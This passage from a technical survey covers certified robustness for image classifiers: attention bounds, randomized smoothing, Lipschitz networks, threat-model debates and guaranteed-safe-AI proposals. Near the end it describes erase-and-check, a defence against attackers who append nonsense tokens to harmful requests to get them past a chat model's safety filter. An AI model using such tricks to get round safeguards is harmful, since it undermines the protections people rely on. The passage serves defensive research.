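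A shortage of training data can't explain why this line of work stopped at 64×64 images, because ImageNet64 has the same 1,281,167 training photographs as full-size ImageNet, only shrunk.

### Attention and normalization

Many current image classifiers and nearly all language models are transformers, which are built around attention. An attention head computes a query from one token (a piece of text or a patch of an image), and a key and a value from each token. The product of the query with each key is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

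*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that attention is hard to certify because of the scores, not the softmax, which is often considered the hard part. The weight on a key is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum, so limits on the scores directly give exact limits on each weight. The scores are harder to handle because each one multiplies a query by a key, and both can vary. An algorithm can quickly find the exact worst case for one head if the query is fixed, but if the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens.

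Interval bounds are loose on attention because IBP treats the query and key as unrelated, even when both depend on the same token. Suppose a token attends to itself, and its query and key both equal t, which lies between −1 and 1. The score is t², which lies between 0 and 1, but IBP bounds it between −1 and 1. A smaller radius wouldn't necessarily fix this for a whole head. Ataei shows that the error of interval bounds on attention shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so it stays a fixed fraction of the head's true range of outputs. The error of his own method shrinks with the square of the radius.

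Ataei tested the method on all the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. This shows how loose linear bounds are on a trained transformer, but the test covers one head at a time and involves no certified training. He also applied the perturbations after layer normalization, which divides each token by its own spread. The experiment therefore leaves out this division, which again combines two varying quantities.

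Certified training has worked on a very small transformer. The 2020 auto_LiRPA paper reports results for a one-layer model with four heads, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative when an attacker may replace up to six words with listed synonyms. After ordinary training, the model had 82.0% standard accuracy. Interval bounds certified only 0.6% of the sentences against a single replacement, and the best linear bounds certified 38.7% against six. After IBP training, standard accuracy was 78.4% and certified accuracy against six replacements was 76.6%. The model used layer normalization without the division, and the sentences had at most 32 tokens.

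Attention is thus harder to bound than a ReLU layer, but a network can adapt to loose bounds on it during training, as convolutional networks do. Whether this still works with dozens of layers is an open question, and the results on depth are discouraging. The difficulty of bounding attention can't have stopped the ImageNet64 line, since none of its networks use attention. It only makes switching to the architectures that do best in ordinary training harder for the field.

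### Large runs that nobody reported

The papers that set the ImageNet64 record describe limited computing resources and report no failed attempt at full-size ImageNet. De Palma ran each experiment on a single graphics card, in some cases one as old as the GTX 1080 Ti from 2017. He tested the teacher with SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R on the smaller datasets but skipped ImageNet64 because of the computation required. Kaulen and colleagues left ImageNet64 out of their search.

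By a rough estimate, a full-size run is probably feasible. A CC-IBP network takes 86 hours to train on ImageNet64. Convolution work grows with the number of pixels, so the same network with a smaller fully connected layer would take about 12 times as long on 224×224 images, or 44 days on one card. Eight cards could finish in less than a week if the work divided evenly. One such run would at least measure the effect of input size, which has so far been argued from theory.

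Tuning the methods as Kaulen and colleagues did, with 300 networks per method, would take almost three years on one GPU for ImageNet64 before any verification, and about 36 years for full-size images. The 14.1% on ImageNet64 comes from a handful of settings, so it probably understates what current methods could reach, given how much that search improved the TinyImageNet results.

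## How other methods reached full-size ImageNet

Two other families of methods have certified classifiers on full-size photographs without passing boxes through the layers. Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. 1-Lipschitz networks are designed to limit how much the output can change when the input changes. Both certify ℓ2 balls on ImageNet, so their radii need converting before they can be compared with the earlier ℓ∞ results.

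### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave randomized smoothing its usual form in 2019. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on many such copies and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives class a on a share pₐ of the noisy copies, and the next most common class on a share p_b. Cohen and colleagues' theorem, as Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) state it in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, guarantees that g returns a for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

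σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(pₐ) − Φ⁻¹(p_b) )

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If p_b is at its largest possible value, 1 − pₐ, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(pₐ). With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 when pₐ is 90% and 1.16 when pₐ is 99%.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote. Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that return a on a share pₐ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Its share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pₐ) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches σ · Φ⁻¹(pₐ). The argument doesn't depend on which layers f has or how many, so smoothing works with any architecture, and Cohen and colleagues could already apply it to ImageNet in 2019.

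The exact share pₐ is unknown, so the program counts votes and uses a lower confidence limit on it. Papers usually accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the limit is only 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the cap is about 2.5σ.

Large samples take a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. Most papers therefore certify 1,000 images or fewer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and certifies CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks almost ten times as fast.

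### Removing the noise first

Smoothing works only if f can recognize very noisy images. An ordinary classifier fails on images with noise of σ = 0.5, a standard deviation of half the full brightness range. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together serve as f.

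Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and at each step it predicts the noise that the image contains. They matched σ to the corresponding step of the model and removed all the noise at once:

cleaned image = noisy image − σ · (predicted noise)

The other methods did not have to train new networks. For ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a 256×256 diffusion model followed by BEiT large, a transformer with 88.6% standard accuracy. No network trained with interval bounds comes near that accuracy on ImageNet.

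The cleaned image differs from the original by σ times the error in the predicted noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured this difference on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grew with σ, so the classifier receives images unlike its training data. They searched for the noise that made the cleaned image hardest to classify, much as PGD searches for an adversarial example, and retrained the classifier on the resulting images. The retrained classifier had the highest ℓ2 certified accuracy reported until then on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

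### A certificate from the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network provides a certificate without sampling. If the input moves by an ℓ2 distance r, the list of scores moves by at most r. The margin between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls by r/√2 and the other rises by r/√2, so it shrinks by at most √2·r. The network's answer therefore cannot change within a radius of

margin / √2

A margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.141, or 36/255, and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41. One forward pass gives the certificate, which holds with certainty. There are no unstable units to split and no time limit.

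An accurate network with this property is hard to build. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, and the product of these constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. For ordinary layers this bound can be far too large. It stays tight if the weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance.

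The two sums from the two-pixel example show the difference from boxes. Dividing them by √2 gives an orthogonal layer:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Applying this layer twice gives back the original x₁ and x₂, so ten such layers leave the input unchanged. IBP multiplies the width of the intervals by √2 in each layer, because a tilted square needs a larger upright box around it, so after ten layers its intervals are 32 times too wide. A rotation or reflection maps an ℓ2 ball to a ball of the same size, so the Lipschitz bound for the ten layers is 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1, which is exact.

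The activation function must also preserve distances. ReLU erases the differences among negative values, so most 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts each pair of values with the larger first.

The bound still isn't exact for a whole network with activations. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network at the ℓ2 radii they certified. At 36/255, they certified 69.9% of the images, and 76.1% survived the attack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, so the gap more than tripled.

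### LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt

*Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reported the first deterministic certificates for ImageNet. Its network, LiResNet, modifies the residual block, which adds a small network's output to its input and makes very deep networks trainable. If the small network g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound on the constant of x + g(x) is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if changes in x and g(x) point in the same direction, and in high dimensions they are usually almost perpendicular. With K = 1, the bound doubles at every block and reaches 262,144 after 18 blocks. LiResNet avoids this loose bound by making g a single convolution with no activation inside, so x + g(x) is also a convolution and the program can estimate its constant directly. A MaxMin activation follows each block.

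On CIFAR-100 at a perturbation radius of 36/255, the certified accuracy of a plain convolutional network fell from 33.9% with 6 blocks to 28.2% with 12, and training failed with 18. LiResNet's certified accuracy rose slightly with added depth, from 35.4% to 36.0%.

Hu, Zou and colleagues also changed the loss. Earlier training penalized only the highest-scoring incorrect class, and on TinyImageNet that class changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the images early in training. Their loss raises every incorrect class's score by the most it could gain within the radius, then applies cross-entropy, so it penalizes all the incorrect classes at once. Even so, going from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 reduced both the standard and the certified accuracy of LiResNet by about 30 points, compared with about 10 points for an ordinary network's accuracy.

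BRONet, the 2025 network of Lai and colleagues, uses layers that are orthogonal by construction. From any matrix V with independent columns it computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This flips the sign of the part of the input that lies in the directions of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the input keeps its length. Earlier orthogonal convolutions relied on repeated approximation, which was slow and sometimes left the layer not quite orthogonal. Lai and colleagues also argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin, so their loss puts less weight on images that already have a comfortable one.

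*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made the networks far larger. It dropped convolutions because a convolution that treats each channel separately preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. Instead, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Training updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by another one close to the identity, which takes a few matrix multiplications, and corrects accumulated rounding errors once per pass over the data.

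| Network | Weights | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 1 | 23.0% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

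The LipNeXt results at the two radii come from separately trained networks, so no single network reaches both 57.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. Network size helped most at the larger radius. At 36/255, the 2-billion-weight network's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with 2 million extra generated images, although its standard accuracy is almost five points higher.

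In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing its depth from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers gave no further gain (26.8%). With plain IBP training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers.

This approach still doesn't work for ordinary transformers. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) point out in *LipShift* that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies quantities that all vary with the input. They replaced attention with shifts, as LipNeXt does, and certified 28.1% of TinyImageNet images at 36/255, compared with 35.0% for LipNeXt.

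Hu, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing certifies more ImageNet images than LiResNet does at the same radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson object that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because its certificates have a chance of being wrong, though below 0.1%, and that reducing this chance takes many more noisy copies of each image.

### Converting the radii

If each of d input values changes by at most e, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most e√d. An ℓ2 ball of radius r therefore contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d and no larger one. Hu, Zou and colleagues used 224×224 images, for which √d is 388. LipNeXt follows LiResNet's overall design and training recipe, so the table assumes the same input size for it. The last column gives the highest certified accuracy among methods based on interval bounds.

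| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Implied ℓ∞ radius | LipNeXt certified | Best interval-based result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 55.8% | 65.1% at 2/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 108/255 | 0.97/255 | 18.0% | 30.7% at 1/255 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 0.09/255 | 41.2% | none |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.66/255 | 22.4% | none |

On the two smaller datasets, the converted certificates are clearly weaker than those of the interval-based networks, even though their implied radii are slightly smaller and LipNeXt also trained on generated images for CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT reaches 28.2% certified accuracy, ten points more than LipNeXt, without the large search for settings that Kaulen and colleagues ran. LipNeXt has higher standard accuracy there, at 45.5% against about 40% for both interval-based networks.

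On ImageNet, both implied ℓ∞ radii are smaller than one brightness step of an 8-bit image, so the converted ball contains no 8-bit image except the original. These certificates therefore guarantee almost nothing against small changes to every pixel. The LipNeXt result does not show that the problem interval-based training addresses has been solved for full-size photographs.

The conversion is unfair to the ℓ2 networks, however, because it discards most of what they certify. A radius of 36/255 covers a 36-step change to a single value or a one-step change to any 1,296 values. A radius of 1 covers a one-step change to any 65,025 of the 150,528 values. The reverse conversion is just as unfair to the interval-based networks. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 also has radius 1/255, and LipNeXt's certificates on TinyImageNet reach 108 times that radius.

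Training also matters, because each network learned to resist one kind of change and the conversion tests it on another. Lai and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 BRONet with ℓ∞ changes, which they had not trained it to resist. At 2/255, 68.8% of the images survived, compared with 65.8% for a SABR network, but at 8/255 only 21.0% survived, compared with 35.7% for SABR. The BRONet certified only 42.5% at the ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which implies an ℓ∞ radius of almost 2/255. Much of its resistance to ℓ∞ changes of that size may be real, but its ℓ2 certificate can't prove it.

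An interval-based certificate for a shrunken image can also apply to the full-size photograph. If the program shrinks a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels, no average can change by more than the largest change to any pixel in it. The 14.1% certified on ImageNet64 at 1/255 would then also hold for changes of up to 1/255 to the original photograph. LipNeXt certifies more images at radius 1, but this implies a smaller ℓ∞ radius, so we cannot tell from these two figures which method is better on ImageNet.

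Smoothing has the same trouble with ℓ∞ changes. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), its leading ℓ∞ results come from converting ℓ2 certificates. Even with σ = 1, a noise standard deviation equal to the full brightness range, the ℓ2 cap of 3.8σ converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only 2.5/255 on a 224×224 image. Several theoretical papers have shown that, for any choice of noise, the largest useful ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

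### SortNet: a Lipschitz network for ℓ∞

A network can also be 1-Lipschitz for ℓ∞ changes, which removes the need to convert from another norm. If no input value changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε, and the certified radius is half the margin. This is usually achieved by keeping the sum of each unit's absolute weights at or below 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that such networks fail on very simple tasks.

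Suppose a network has to detect whether any of its 100 input values is 1 when the others are 0. The all-zero input and an input with a single 1 differ by 1 in one value, so a classifier could be robust up to a radius of 0.5. A unit that averages the values outputs 0 for the first input and 0.01 for the second, which certifies a radius of only 0.005. The theorem shows that extra layers do not help. With d input values, no network of this standard kind can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on every such example. Taking the maximum of the values solves the problem, because the maximum goes from 0 to 1 and never changes by more than the largest change to any value.

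SortNet builds this operation into every unit. A unit adds a learned constant to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum with weights

(1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

for a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5 and the values 3 and 1, the sum is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. Sorting is slow, so training drops each value with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. Half the time this gives 3, a quarter of the time 1 and otherwise 0, which averages 1.75 as well. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 14 seconds per pass over the data, less than IBP.

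The table compares SortNet with the highest interval-based results.

| Benchmark | SortNet standard | SortNet certified | Best interval-based certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 65.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 18.18% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79% | 9.54% | 14.1% |

SortNet does better than the other methods only at 8/255, where it leads by more than four points. Its accuracy under a PGD attack at that radius is 41.50%, close to its certified accuracy, so its bound is nearly tight. Interval-based training can also get nearly tight bounds at this radius, but the ReLU networks it produces are less robust.

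SortNet is probably weaker on the other benchmarks because it is fully connected, so its design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues name convolutional versions as a next step. For the 64×64 datasets, they put a small ordinary network on top of SortNet and certified that part with interval bounds. On ImageNet64, a SortNet backbone with about four times the training time raised certified accuracy only from 9.02% to 9.54%.

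## What certified training was expected to deliver, and what its certificates cover

Every method described so far proves that an image classifier's answer stays the same throughout a ball. When this work began, some researchers mainly wanted a defence that no new attack could break. Others hoped the work would be an early step towards proving that advanced AI systems behave as intended.

### Expectations from 2017 to 2019

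Wong and Kolter wanted proofs to end an arms race in which researchers kept breaking each other's defences. Researchers had recently broken many of the defences submitted to one major conference before the reviews were finished. Wong and Kolter called their results relatively small-scale and gave their method "some chance of success even in large networks". They also thought similar techniques might help with other problems that involve searching over a network's inputs.

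Later method papers mentioned applications only briefly. Zhang and colleagues named autonomous driving and facial recognition, and Müller and colleagues mentioned only "safety-critical domains". Both groups tested their methods on the usual small images.

The cleverhans blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (June 2017) argued that security requires a guarantee about which inputs a model handles correctly. This guarantee, it said, would "almost certainly be grounded in formal verification", meaning a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification.

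A DeepMind team set out the broadest programme in March 2019, in a post first titled *Towards Robust and Verified AI* and now called *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019). The post defines a bug as any behaviour that is inconsistent with a system's specification. A specification could require a model to be robust to small changes, avoid catastrophic failures or make predictions that obey the laws of physics. The team proposed to search for violations, train models to meet the specification and then prove that they do. In one search, agents that on average navigated 3D mazes as well as people failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes.

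Interval bound propagation was the team's main example of training to a specification, and Gowal and colleagues called it "an important step towards the vision of specification-driven ML". Kohli and colleagues wrote that reaching that vision needed much more work, and they gave no date for it. They expected the next advance in training to come from tighter bounds, but most of the later gains came from adding attacks to the interval loss.

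The case for proof over testing is strongest when a single failure could be disastrous. Introducing an interview with Kohli, the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours said that future mistakes by autonomous systems may have such large consequences that even small failure probabilities will be unacceptable. Testing can't easily rule them out. If a system passes 10,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 3,300 times, and only on inputs like those in the tests.

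### What one certificate covers

A certificate covers one network, one input and one ball around that input. On a labelled test image, it proves that the network's answer is correct and stays the same throughout the ball. In ordinary use there is no label, so the verifier takes the network's answer as the true class and can prove only that the answer is stable. As Wong and Kolter note, the network "could still be predicting the wrong class". For example, a network that answers "cat" for every image would get a certificate for every image at every radius.

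A proof of stability can still help detect attacks. Suppose an attacker takes an image that the network classifies correctly and moves it by at most ε. The original then lies in the ball around the altered image. If the program certifies the altered image, the network must give both images the same, correct answer. So a certified input can't be the result of a successful attack of that size. Wong and Kolter suggested flagging every input without a certificate, which catches all such attacks but also raises false alarms. With their MNIST network at radius 0.1, this rule would flag about 4% of the test digits that the network classifies correctly. With CC-Dist's CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, it would flag more than a third of the correctly classified test images.

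Later progress made this use harder. The program has to check each image as it arrives, and interval bounds are fast enough for that, but they certify almost nothing on the best networks at 2/255. An operator would need branch and bound, which can take minutes per image. A system that must answer at once therefore can't use most of the proofs behind the high certified accuracies at small radii.

### Attackers who leave the ball

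Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, raised the main objection in July 2018 in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Goodfellow's 2014 paper had helped to establish small changes to an input as the standard test. The group surveyed more than fifty papers on defences, including one by Wong and colleagues on certified training. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers face such a limit and found no compelling example.

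Real attackers have different limits, and often don't need to keep their changes small. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. Spammers write their messages from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The ball also leaves out some changes that people barely notice, such as shifting a picture by one pixel, which for most images is a large change by any of the usual distance measures.

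Gilmer and colleagues tested the point on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which other researchers had failed to break at a radius of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, so the digits stayed readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a straight line at a random angle across each image, an attack that needs no knowledge of the network. The median number of tries before an error was six. The network was adversarially trained, but a certificate at radius 0.3 would not have covered these images either, because the changes were much larger than 0.3.

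An attacker may succeed without changing any inputs, by submitting ordinary ones and waiting for a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Any defence that lowers standard accuracy makes this attack easier, and certified training lowers accuracy a lot.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight ordinary errors deserve. He thought security also depends on whether attackers can find errors easily and repeat them. He proposed choosing between networks by estimating how often an attacker will be present.

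De Palma's two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 are an adversarially trained teacher and a certified student. If attackers use only known methods, the teacher is the better choice however often they appear, because it is more accurate both on unaltered images and under AutoAttack. The student is better only if stronger attacks exist. In the extreme case, where an unknown attack breaks every image that lacks a proof, the teacher gets 1.2% of the attacked images right and the student 64.4%. The student is then more accurate overall once attackers supply about one input in ten. The real threshold is likely to be higher, since most of the teacher's unproved images are probably robust.

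### The ball as a test case

The reply to this objection is that the norm ball was only meant as a first test. Kohli and colleagues called small changes to images "an excellent testbed" for methods of testing, training and proof, and wrote that they had begun to explore specifications directly relevant to the real world. Gilmer and colleagues agree that the norm ball began as a toy problem, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose because it was easy to evaluate, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. But Gilmer and colleagues argue that this had not happened by 2018, because the best defences trained directly on the chosen distance and did not seem to protect against other kinds of change.

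Both sides can be right, because a network trained for one ball may fail elsewhere while the bounding method still works for other specifications. Gowal and colleagues state the general form as

c·z + d ≤ 0 for every input in a given set

where z is the list of the network's outputs, and c and d are fixed numbers. Robustness is the case where the set is a ball and the left-hand side is a rival's score minus the true class's score. A rule for a braking system could take the same form. For example, the score for "keep going" must stay below the score for "brake" whenever the distance ahead is between 0 and 10 metres.

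The set can also describe a different kind of change. Suppose every pixel value of a photograph may rise or fall by the same amount, up to ε, as when the lighting changes. If c·x + d is a linear lower bound on the margin over these images, where c now holds one coefficient per pixel value, then

margin ≥ c·x + d − ε·|Σcⱼ|

For the full ball, the last term is ε·Σ|cⱼ|, which is usually much larger because positive and negative coefficients can't cancel. A program may therefore certify a far larger change in brightness than in individual pixels.

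Certification works only if someone can specify the set of inputs to be covered. Nobody has a formula that describes all the pictures that still show a particular face, or all the emails that still carry a particular advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues point out that some of the best available measures of whether two images have similar content are themselves neural networks, so they are vulnerable to the same kind of adversarial examples that the certificate is meant to rule out.

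### Certificates for text

Language models make this problem harder because text is discrete. It has no direct equivalent of changing each pixel by at most 2/255, and adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A certificate could cover a ball around each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model, but most points in that ball correspond to no word, and a synonym may lie outside it.

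One solution is to list the allowed changes, as Xu and colleagues did with synonyms for their one-layer transformer. Interval bounds cover all combinations of these changes at once, and the number of combinations is large even for short texts. If each of 32 words had eight synonyms, there would be about 240 billion ways to replace exactly six of them.

Researchers have tried to get guarantees for large chat models without bounding the network, much as randomized smoothing does for images. Kumar and colleagues' 2023 method, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the model. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 nonsense tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past the filter. The program runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter classifies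 that request as harmful, the program blocks the prompt whatever the attacker added.

The guarantee is therefore exactly as good as the filter is on unaltered requests. The program can also flag a harmless prompt, because a shortened version of it can look harmful. "How do I kill a process in Linux" becomes "How do I kill a" when the last three words are gone. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows quickly, reaching 166,751 for a 100-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens.

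The certificate covers only added tokens, so it does not cover reworded requests. Gilmer and colleagues' objection applies here too, because people who want harmful answers from a chatbot care about the content of the request and have no reason to keep its wording.

### Guarantees for advanced systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, revived the larger hope. Its design has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an image classifier, the ball serves as the world model, the specification is that the margins are positive, and a program such as α,β-CROWN is the verifier. Certified training is therefore a very small example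 of the same design, with a world model and specification that fit on one line.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply those parts for a system that acts in the real world. A proof holds only for the world model, so it fails if the model leaves out something that matters. Nobody knows how to write "causes no catastrophe" as a formal specification either, and a better verifier would solve neither problem.

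Network size is a separate difficulty, but certified training gives some reason for optimism because it can make a network much easier to verify, as it did for De Palma's student network. Robustness may also be an unusually demanding property, because it constrains the network's behaviour around every input. A network might satisfy a simpler rule by a wide margin, and training it so that this can be proved might reduce its performance much less. No result described here tests this on a large model.

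The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on replacing the proof with an estimate. It plans to build a hard-to-fool estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This resembles training on an unsound loss such as SABR's, but without a verifier to check the result afterwards, so an estimate that is too low could go unnoticed. ARC is looking for estimators that do at least as well as running a network on random samples. The average-case version of this goal concerns networks drawn at random from an architecture, so reaching it would not guarantee a good estimate for a particular trained model.
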